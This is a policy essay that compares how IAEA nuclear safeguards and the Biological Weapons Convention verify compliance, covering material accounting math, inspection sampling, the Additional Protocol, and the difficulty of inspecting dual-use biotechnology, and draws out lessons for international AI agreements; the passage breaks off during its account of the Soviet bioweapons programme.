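# Why biotechnology rules are harder to enforce than nuclear nonproliferation, and what that means for overseeing AI

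## What the nuclear and biological treaties require

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are the main international agreements against the spread of nuclear and biological weapons. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and the BWC followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly every country belongs to both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that NPT members keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. No organisation carries out equivalent inspections for the BWC, and most control over dangerous biological research comes from national laws, which vary considerably between countries.

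People who work on international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to the history of the nuclear and biological treaties for guidance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security arrangements, including the IAEA and the BWC, to inform a future AI agreement. Whether AI is more like the nuclear or the biological case depends partly on why the two turned out so differently, which is not settled.

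### The nuclear bargain

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, which the treaty describes as a right, and a promise by all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many non-nuclear members think the five have done far too little to disarm. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

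Article III of the treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that places all its nuclear material under safeguards, meaning the agency's accounting, inspection and surveillance measures. The state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They also leave cameras and tamper-evident seals in place between visits. Their benchmark is a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

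An agreement of this kind lets inspectors check what a state declares, but they have limited means of finding what it hides. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them more information and wider access so they can also look for undeclared material. The European Union told the IAEA's governing board that the two agreements together are the current standard for verification under the NPT (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

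Not every state meets that standard, so the IAEA's yearly findings differ between states. According to the European Union, the agency found for 2025 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". It was still evaluating the evidence for another 63 states with both agreements in force. An IAEA summary for 2024, republished by Energy Jobline (2025), lists 31 states with a basic agreement but no Additional Protocol. For those states, the agency could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use. Three non-nuclear members had no agreement in force, though Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into effect. Some other states with little or no nuclear material still have an outdated protocol that limits inspections so much that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

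The five nuclear powers are largely exempt from these requirements. Under their voluntary offers, the agency checks material in "selected facilities", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items. So the nuclear system, usually treated as the model of a working inspection regime, is strict mainly towards countries that have already given up nuclear weapons.

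### The biological ban

The BWC applies the same ban to all its members rather than dividing them into two classes. The treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, summarises its articles in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological …* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Six of the articles matter here.

- Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons.
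- Article III forbids them to pass such weapons to anyone, or to help anyone else get them.
- Article IV requires each member to take whatever measures it needs to prevent these activities on its own territory. National laboratory rules and criminal laws come in here.
- Article V obliges members to consult one another when a problem arises.
- Article VI lets a member take a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
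- Article X commits members to share biological science and technology for peaceful purposes and to avoid hampering each other's development.

Articles III and X are in tension because a buyer may see a shipment of equipment as peaceful exchange while a cautious seller sees it as proliferation. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, notes that each member decides for itself how far the Article X duty to cooperate extends.

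Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins whenever their type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A vaccine company may keep anthrax bacteria, for example, but only in amounts that vaccine work could explain. Because the article does not list specific agents, it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, but it also leaves a great deal to interpretation. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, asks at what point high-throughput gene editing or automated fermentation stops being peaceful research and becomes weapons capacity, and the treaty's wording gives no answer. He argues that the treaty clearly condemns the end product but does not address the earlier work that makes it possible.

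The BWC also lacks inspectors, numerical thresholds and an organisation to run it. The Implementation Support Unit contrasts the BWC with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own organisation. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the BWC, but the effort failed in 2001.

In its place, members agreed in 1986 to send each other yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). The reports covered four areas at first. Members expanded them in 1991 and revised them in 2011, and they now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, the publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the contents, and each state decides whether to publish its own. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of reports on BWC meetings by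 the analyst Richard Guthrie, counts 106 submissions in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the highest totals so far. The convention has 189 members, so about two in five did not submit a report even in 2024.

Even fewer members report regularly. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, found that only 60 had reported every year since 2020 and that 35 had never reported. They attribute the gaps mostly to overstretched ministries and less to political resistance. That is plausible, since each report needs information from health, agriculture, defence and science departments that may rarely talk to each other. But even if every member reported, the reports could not replace inspections. Guthrie notes broad agreement that they contain too little detail to judge compliance.

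Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group works by consensus, which members have rarely reached. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the annual meeting that December could not agree on its rules of procedure and closed on the first of its three scheduled days. By September 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the working group had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained divided over transfer controls. It had five negotiating days left, 7 to 11 December, before a review conference in 2027.

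### The two institutions compared

The IAEA's membership and staff numbers below come from CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, and its finances from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported the inspection count from a video shown at an agency symposium. The information in the biological column comes from the Implementation Support Unit.

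| | Nuclear (IAEA) | Biological (BWC) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 181 states in December 2025; safeguards agreements with 191 | 189 states |
| Staff | About 2,500 | 4, in the Implementation Support Unit |
| Budget | €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification | No agency to fund; members pay for the support unit |
| Inspections a year | Nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 2025 | None |
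| Who judges a violation | The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council | No standing body; members consult each other or complain to the Security Council |

The two treaties have almost the same membership, so a lack of signatures cannot explain the difference in enforcement. The staff figures overstate the gap somewhat, because most of the IAEA's programmes, including its work on reactor safety, cancer treatment and food, do not check for treaty violations. Verification takes 39 per cent of the agency's operating budget. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the agency still collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals. The four people in the biological treaty's unit organise meetings, collect the yearly reports and help countries to join and carry out the treaty, but they have no mandate to inspect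 anything.

The IAEA is also short of money. Its members held the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, while the agency reports a record amount of nuclear material under safeguards. The European Union warned that more than half of the members had yet to pay their contributions. For the BWC, even small sums are an obstacle. The BioWeapons Prevention Project cites estimates that a first round of strengthening the convention would cost two to three times its current budget, at a time when many governments allow international bodies no budget growth.

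### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Discussions of arms control often fail to distinguish compliance, verification and enforcement. Suppose a restaurant must keep raw chicken below a certain temperature. A cook who does so complies, whether or not anyone checks. An inspector who checks the fridge's temperature and reads its log is carrying out verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the restaurant complies. If the fridge is too warm, fining the restaurant or ordering the kitchen to close is enforcement.

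Each can exist without the others. Most BWC members probably comply, but no one verifies that they do. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, the convention's procedures never detected it. Defectors revealed it. Iran shows a different gap. The IAEA has said publicly that it cannot verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, and the European Union called on Iran in June 2026 to return to full compliance, but inspectors have not regained access to the material.

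The IAEA cannot punish anyone. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectors report to the Board, which can refer a state to the Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Complaints under the BWC also end up before the Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each hold a veto. On paper, the two treaties therefore differ much less in enforcement than in verification. When people say that nuclear rules are easier to enforce, they mean in large part that violations are easier to find and prove.

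### Dual use, and the AI terms

Verification is hardest when a technology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment or material can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. The overlap is wider in biology. For example, according to Smith and colleagues, AI tools that improve gene sequencing and synthesis speed up vaccine discovery but could also help someone develop a transmissible weapon. Giordano adds that a biological weapon may now be a workflow of data, design software, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments, rather than a single object that an inspector could find.

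Wasil and colleagues chose their cases because they regard AI as dual use too. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running vast numbers of calculations that adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Compute means both this computing work and the chips that do it, and running the finished model takes compute too. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the weights can be copied like any other file. A developer can also get part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

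### Where the explanations part

Some writers attribute the difference between the two treaties to the nature of the material, some to governments' choices, and some to the number of people and organisations involved. They disagree over five questions, all of which also apply to AI.

1. Can outsiders count the activity? Uranium and plutonium have a mass that inspectors can measure. A few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. AI has something of both, because chips are physical objects and model weights are files.
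2. Can anyone tell forbidden work from permitted work? Under the general purpose criterion the answer turns on purpose, which an inspector has to infer.
3. How many actors need watching? In 2024 the IAEA carried out its checks at a little over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and it reached them through governments that had agreed to let it in. Biological work goes on in universities, start-ups and contract laboratories, many of which have never dealt with an arms inspector.
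4. Can inspectors look without learning secrets? Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the BWC out of concern for proprietary information.
5. What follows when someone finds a violation? Both treaties send the hardest cases to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action against itself or a friend.

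## The view that nuclear rules work because the material can be counted

The simplest explanation of why nuclear rules are easier to enforce is physical. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody can mine either. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It behaves chemically like the much more common uranium-238, so a plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Another plant then has to dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing.

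The plants that make bomb material are large and expensive, need parts that few companies make, and leave traces of what they handle on nearby surfaces. Bomb material is therefore a chokepoint, meaning a scarce, necessary input that outsiders can track. Knowledge of how a bomb works has spread widely since 1945, but a government still can't build one without the material.

Uranium and plutonium are also well suited to accounting. They do not multiply, and outside a reactor they disappear only through radioactive decay, which physicists can calculate. Allowing for decay, any material that entered a building is either still there or has been removed.

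### Thresholds and deadlines

A count is useful only if inspectors know how much missing material matters and how soon they have to notice. The significant quantities and conversion times in the table below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Conversion times are estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the agency's goals for detecting a loss. Edwin Lyman was then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

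| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
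| Natural and low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The deadlines follow the conversion times only loosely. A state that took plutonium metal could finish the metal parts in ten days, well before the one-month deadline. But the conversion times apply only if the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly.

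The agency still uses these goals. In July 2025, it cited the one-month goal when it told Iran that a check of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It can relax the deadlines for states with an Additional Protocol where it has found no sign of hidden activity.

The significant quantity is a planning number for inspections that allows for losses in manufacturing, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Many writers mistakenly describe it as the least material that a bomb needs. Some critics consider the figure much too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton weapon needs between 3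 and 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on the maker's skill. If the critics are right, a state could take enough material for a bomb while staying below the significant quantity.

### How inspectors keep the count

Safeguards begin when a state declares a new nuclear plant to the IAEA, which it must do as soon as it decides to build one. The declaration includes the plant's layout and how material will move through it. The agency uses this design to divide the plant into accounting zones and choose where to measure what goes in and out. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone, and the state uses these ledgers to report to the agency.

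About once a year the operator measures everything in the zone and compares the result with the ledger. Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships out 290 kg and ends the year with a measured stock of 127 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 120 + 300 − 290 − 127 = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg may be stuck inside pipes, it may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it. This question rarely comes up at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel arrives and leaves in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, and the difference between the count and the records should be exactly zero. The difference is almost never zero at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, known as bulk-handling plants. These include the enrichment and reprocessing plants that matter most for bombs.

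Inspectors also have to check that the operator's figures are true. They cannot measure every container, so they take a random sample, and the IAEA has a formula for its size. Say a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. An operator who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four. If inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, they need to measure

200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 88 cans

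where 0.1 is the accepted chance of missing all four. A careful operator might instead skim 40 grams from each can. Every can would then be 2 per cent short, and only a precise measurement would reveal it. Inspectors therefore use quick radiation checks to find empty or half-empty containers and send a few samples to the agency's laboratory in Austria for exact analysis.

The seals and cameras also save inspectors work. If a seal is intact, inspectors know nobody has opened the container since the last measurement, so they don't need to measure its contents again. Some seals contain electronics that log each opening. Unattended radiation detectors can record used fuel as it leaves a reactor or passes through a gateway. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". It is easy to lose, and the agency lost it at the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025.

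Unlike these methods, environmental sampling can reveal a plant that a state never declared, or a secret use of a declared one. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean piece of cotton, and a laboratory then looks for uranium and plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared. The method is so sensitive that contamination is a serious risk. Samplers work in pairs and first swipe their own hands and clothes, so the laboratory can rule out particles they brought with them.

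Last, the agency judges the country as a whole. Its analysts work out every technically plausible route the state could take to obtain one significant quantity. One route might be to divert declared used fuel, reprocess it secretly in a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts plan inspections to cover each step, without assuming anything about whether the state wants a bomb. They also use satellite images, and the agency acquired more than 2,800 of these in 2025, according to Xinhua. The agency reaches its "broader conclusion" about a state only if it finds no sign of diverted material, misused plants or undeclared activity anywhere in the country.

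### How much can go missing unnoticed

Inspectors can't tell much from the 3 kg in the example until they know how accurate the measurements are. Even if nobody has taken anything, measurement errors will scatter the results of many balances around zero, with a standard deviation written as σ. Inspectors raise an alarm when a result exceeds a chosen level. If they accept false alarms in 5 per cent of balances where nothing has been taken, that level must be 1.645σ, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645σ above its mean.

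Now suppose someone does remove material. The results then scatter around the amount removed instead of around zero. For 95 per cent of them to land above the alarm level, the amount removed has to be another 1.645σ higher. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Catching a loss of 8 kg requires a σ of no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. The alarm level would then be 4 kg, so the missing 3 kg in the example would not set off the alarm.

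A small plant can come close to detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. For a plant that handles 300 kg a year, that is 3 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is about 10 kg. But the error grows with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, so inspectors can reliably detect only a loss of about 260 kg or more, which is over 30 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg, the plant would have to cut its error to 0.03 per cent.

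Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group. Lyman recounts that Miller applied the formula to the large plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg. The IAEA was already using the same formula to set a looser target for large plants, based on what its instruments could detect, but it later dropped that target. Lyman suspects the change hid an embarrassing number, though he acknowledges that others saw it as a move to stricter standards.

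He would also like inspectors to accept more false alarms, as airport security does, but that would help less than it seems. Even if one in five material balances set off an alarm when nothing had been diverted, the smallest detectable loss at the 8,000 kg plant would still be about 200 kg. The IAEA gives 1 per cent as a typical false-alarm rate, which raises the smallest detectable loss to more than 300 kg. The agency's caution is understandable, because a false alarm at a nuclear plant amounts to a suspicion that a government is building a bomb.

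Closing the accounts more often would help more. If the large plant could do so every month, each balance would cover about 670 kg and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. A theft spread over the year would still be much harder to detect. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve balances, but an instrument that always reads slightly high adds the same error every month.

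The discrepancies at real plants have been large. Lyman describes several:

- At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, 69 kg had gone missing from the accounts by 1994, mostly as powder stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 the gap was under 10 kg.
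- At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan disclosed in 2003 that measured plutonium had fallen 206 kg short of the estimated amount in the fuel the plant had received since 1977. It later attributed all but 59 kg to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay.
- At the Thorp plant at Sellafield in England, a pipe leaked for months until about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium lay on the floor of a sealed cell. The operator and the European inspectorate had said in 2001 that the plant tracked its material in near real time. The accounts did give the first warning, but only eight months after the leak began.

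Lyman reports no theft or diversion in any of these cases. But for months or years nobody could show that all the plutonium was there, which is evidence against the claim that nuclear material is easy to count.

The IAEA holds that safeguards do not have to rely on the material balance alone. Its glossary describes accounting as "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance as complementing it. The argument has some force, because an operator who hides 8 kg in the measurement error still has to carry it out of a heavily shielded building, past cameras and radiation detectors. J. E. Lovett also disagreed with Miller in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective", published that July by the American Physical Society (1990).

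But the extra measures depend on the measurements they are meant to support. When a camera fails or a seal breaks, the agency measures the material again, and in a large plant that measurement may be too rough to show whether 8 kg is missing. According to the glossary itself, the chance of detecting a loss hidden in the accounts is low where a plant handles very large amounts. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* includes a passage in which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted that the agency had never demonstrated that it could safeguard large plants.

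Counting works well in most countries with nuclear power, because they have reactors but no reprocessing plant, and inspectors there mainly count fuel assemblies. It works poorly at a handful of plants, but those plants produce material a bomb-maker could use within weeks.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Measurement error matters only for material that inspectors know about. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared fuel in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers to search, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

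Iraq had put much of its effort into calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with giant magnets. The United States had used them to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely gave them up as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to build them again. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to make a bomb before inspectors noticed. The Gulf War ended both programs.

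The episode gives the physical explanation some support. Once inspectors could go where they wanted, Iraq found the equipment very hard to hide. In June 1991 an inspection team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. But inspectors had missed the programme completely in the 1980s, when the uranium was just as heavy and the magnets just as large. The difference in 1991 was that inspectors had more access. Wasil and colleagues likewise attribute much of the IAEA's effectiveness to its inspection powers.

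The agency's mandate had always covered undeclared material, but in practice the agency had checked declared material at declared sites. In 1993 it began a reform effort called Programme 93+2 to test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It decided that it could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but that the rest needed new legal authority, which led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

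In addition to its nuclear material, a state with a protocol in force must report to the agency on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with a day's notice, and take environmental samples. They can also ask to take samples at other locations, which helps when a national intelligence service passes on a tip about a suspicious building. Sampling across a whole region to look for a plant at an unknown location still needs the approval of the agency's Board.

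In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared nuclear inspections before and after the Additional Protocol to assess whether governments could verify rules on AI chips. Under the older system, inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, though in each case the state gave up the programme or outsiders discovered it before it produced a weapon. Baker found no known major failure in states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

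That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Baker counted only a few known attempts at serious violations across all the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those for missile treaties and test bans. An undiscovered plant would not appear in the record. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government with something to hide has good reason not to sign. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. According to Lyman, the agency's own head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every hidden site.

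### What export controls add

A state that wants a secret enrichment plant usually has to buy some of the equipment abroad. Supplier countries began to coordinate their export rules in 1971, in a group named after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger. The group drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment. Members export listed items to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved will be under IAEA safeguards.

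India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed large gaps in these rules. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines, published since 1978, also cover nuclear technology, the physical protection of material and resale to third countries. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a second list for dual-use goods, such as high-strength metals and precision machine tools, that could help build a bomb or an unsafeguarded plant.

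Export controls make nuclear equipment harder to obtain and also help inspectors. States with an Additional Protocol report their exports of trigger-list equipment to the IAEA, which can then ask the buyer where a shipment went. A state has more trouble hiding an undeclared centrifuge plant if another government has reported the sale of the parts.

However, the controls depend on how strong each country's laws are. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan spent years selling centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and had parts made in countries with weak controls, including Malaysia. The IAEA belongs to neither suppliers' group and has no say in what they permit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus and can waive its own rules. In 2008 it waived them to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, which has never joined the NPT and whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

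## The view that biological work cannot be verified

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American special negotiator for chemical and biological arms control, told a meeting in Geneva that the United States would not support the inspection protocol that BWC members had been negotiating for six and a half years. According to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by USINFO, the State Department's information service, American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information", so no amendment could fix the protocol.

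Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey, a senior State Department official for verification, had set out the technical case to Congress. James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had worked on the BWC in the early 1970s, answered him at the same hearing. Their exchange, printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), covers most of the arguments people still use.

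James Lewis (2026) takes a milder version of this view in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. Lewis was responding to calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons. Most of his doubts are political. He thinks the major powers do not yet agree on the danger, and that each extra participant makes a deal harder. But he also argues that biological controls easily become too restrictive because so much of the equipment is dual use, and notes that earlier efforts even considered restrictions on breweries. He adds that verification from a distance is difficult without the consent of the country concerned. IAEA inspectors also depend on consent, so this difficulty applies to nuclear verification too.

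Some specialists on the BWC go further than Lewis. They increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible, according to Lucas Fluegel (2025) in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

### Why inspectors cannot keep a count

Unlike uranium and plutonium, living organisms multiply, and harmless baker's yeast shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one gram of yeast doubles every two hours and always has enough food, air and space. After 20 doublings, or 40 hours, its mass is

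1 g × 2^20 = 1,048,576 g

or about a tonne. Starting with less yeast causes only a short delay, because

time needed = 2 hours × log₂(final mass ÷ starting mass)

A baker who starts with a kilogram of yeast reaches a tonne in 20 hours, and one who starts with a gram takes 40. A "significant quantity" of a living organism would therefore mean very little, since almost any amount could become a large one within days.

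The yearly balance of stocks and shipments also fails, because one gram missing from a tonne is one part in a million, far below the measurement error of even a small plutonium plant. A tonne of yeast still growing at this rate would also replace the missing gram in about a hundredth of a second.

But growing a tonne of yeast takes large tanks and a great deal of sugar, and a legitimate producer also needs customers. Inspectors can count tanks and deliveries, and they can ask why a plant has ten times the capacity its products require. UN inspectors in Iraq found a discrepancy of roughly that kind. Because organisms multiply, an accounting system like the IAEA's would not work, but other kinds of inspection are still possible.

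### Permitted and forbidden work look alike

Vaccine plants, weapons plants and many unrelated businesses can use the same equipment. Lacey told the House Committee on Government Reform that a full list of sites capable of weapons work would have to include brewers, yogurt makers and many academic laboratories. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said that their number and locations changed often.

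He contrasted this with chemical weapons. Their ingredients are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons companies make them at a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments can declare all such plants, so inspectors who find an undeclared one have reason to be suspicious, whereas finding an undeclared fermentation tank does not prove that anyone is making weapons.

The draft protocol therefore asked governments to declare only certain kinds of site, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 300 and received six visits a year, each declared site would be visited once every 50 years on average. Undeclared sites would receive no routine visits. Mahley complained of "twice-removed randomness" and added that most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which were the least likely to be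 building weapons.

The small scale of biological work makes it harder to find. Lacey said that a militarily useful stock of chemical agent weighs many tons, while a comparable biological stock weighs pounds, and that the equipment could fit in a small part of an ordinary building. Nothing outside the building would reveal it. A hidden centrifuge plant is also hard to spot, but its builder needs uranium and parts that outsiders can trace.

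Even if inspectors found the right building, they would have to judge the purpose of the work there, as the general purpose criterion requires. Nathan Paxton gives the example of botulinum toxin in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2024). American law strictly regulates the toxin as a dangerous agent, yet American companies make large quantities of it for cosmetic and medical use. Paxton thinks a rival's view of this industry probably depends on what the rival already believes about American intentions.

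Leonard replied that the nuclear and chemical treaties also depend on purpose and deal with dual-use technology, and that both are reasonably well verified. He is right about the treaties, but their inspectors can use physical evidence as a proxy for purpose. If inspectors find weapons-grade uranium at a plant declared to make reactor fuel, they don't need to establish the operator's intent. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its general ban with lists of chemicals and threshold quantities for inspection. BWC members could agree on a list of organisms, but any threshold would run into the problem with the yeast.

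In the NTI collection, Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, explains the difference more carefully. He and Jane Vaynman studied the weapons technologies of the past 150 years and asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of each one, and how closely each is tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The table shows how they expect each combination of answers to affect arms control.

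| | Hard to tell military from civilian use | Easy to tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Largely separate from other activity** | Nuclear fuel production: states need intrusive inspections, but can tolerate them | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for verification |
| **Closely tied to other activity** | Biotechnology, cyber capabilities: the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but will not accept them | Many conventional weapons: states need less inspection, but inspections risk exposing secrets |

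Nuclear technology is therefore no easier to judge than biotechnology on the first question. States accept inspectors partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about anything else, whereas a biotechnology company may have commercial secrets in every room. Volpe also puts foundation models, which are large AI models, in the dead zone. He lists no agreement for almost any technology there except the BWC, which has no verification.

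### Clean-ups and false assurance

A violator may also have time to destroy the evidence. Heat or disinfectant kills a culture of microbes quickly, whereas uranium particles can cling to a wall for years. Lacey pointed out that an international body would have to approve an inspection and send a team, which would probably give the violator enough time to clean up. If something suspicious remained, the host could offer a peaceful explanation or, as a last resort, use the rules that protect trade secrets to keep inspectors away from it.

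Leonard answered that a clean-up can go wrong, and that inspectors in Iraq had found traces at a site that had been cleaned up. A government planning to cheat would also have to worry about defectors.

If an inspection finds nothing, other governments may relax when they should not. Whether they should depends on how likely the inspection was to catch a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour has a secret programme, and that an inspection would uncover such a programme one time in five. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance is

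(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent

A weak inspection that finds nothing should barely change the government's mind. The same result from an inspection that would detect a violation nine times in ten would cut the chance of one to about 1 per cent. A weak inspection therefore gives false assurance only to people who overrate it, but a government that wants good relations with its neighbour has strong reason to overrate it.

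The same weak inspections look more threatening to the violator. If each yearly visit has a one-in-five chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one of five visits detects it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. This assumes that the visits are independent, but a cover story that works once may work every time. Leonard relied on this kind of deterrence. He admitted that the protocol could not detect violations with high confidence, but thought that governments tempted to cheat would overestimate American intelligence and be cautious. He also expected a government with a weapons programme to stay out of the protocol, which would draw some attention to that government but leave inspectors visiting only countries without such programmes.

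### The Soviet programme

The sceptics' main evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest known violation of the BWC. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. According to Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the Soviet government decided at about the same time to establish a large programme based on the latest biotechnology. In 1973, a year after signing the BWC, it set up Biopreparat, which carried out weapons research behind a civilian front.

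Nobody outside Russia knows how large the whole programme was. A common estimate is that it employed about 60,000 people at its peak, but this rests largely on the account of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. The Defence Ministry ran the more important part, and most of that remains secret.

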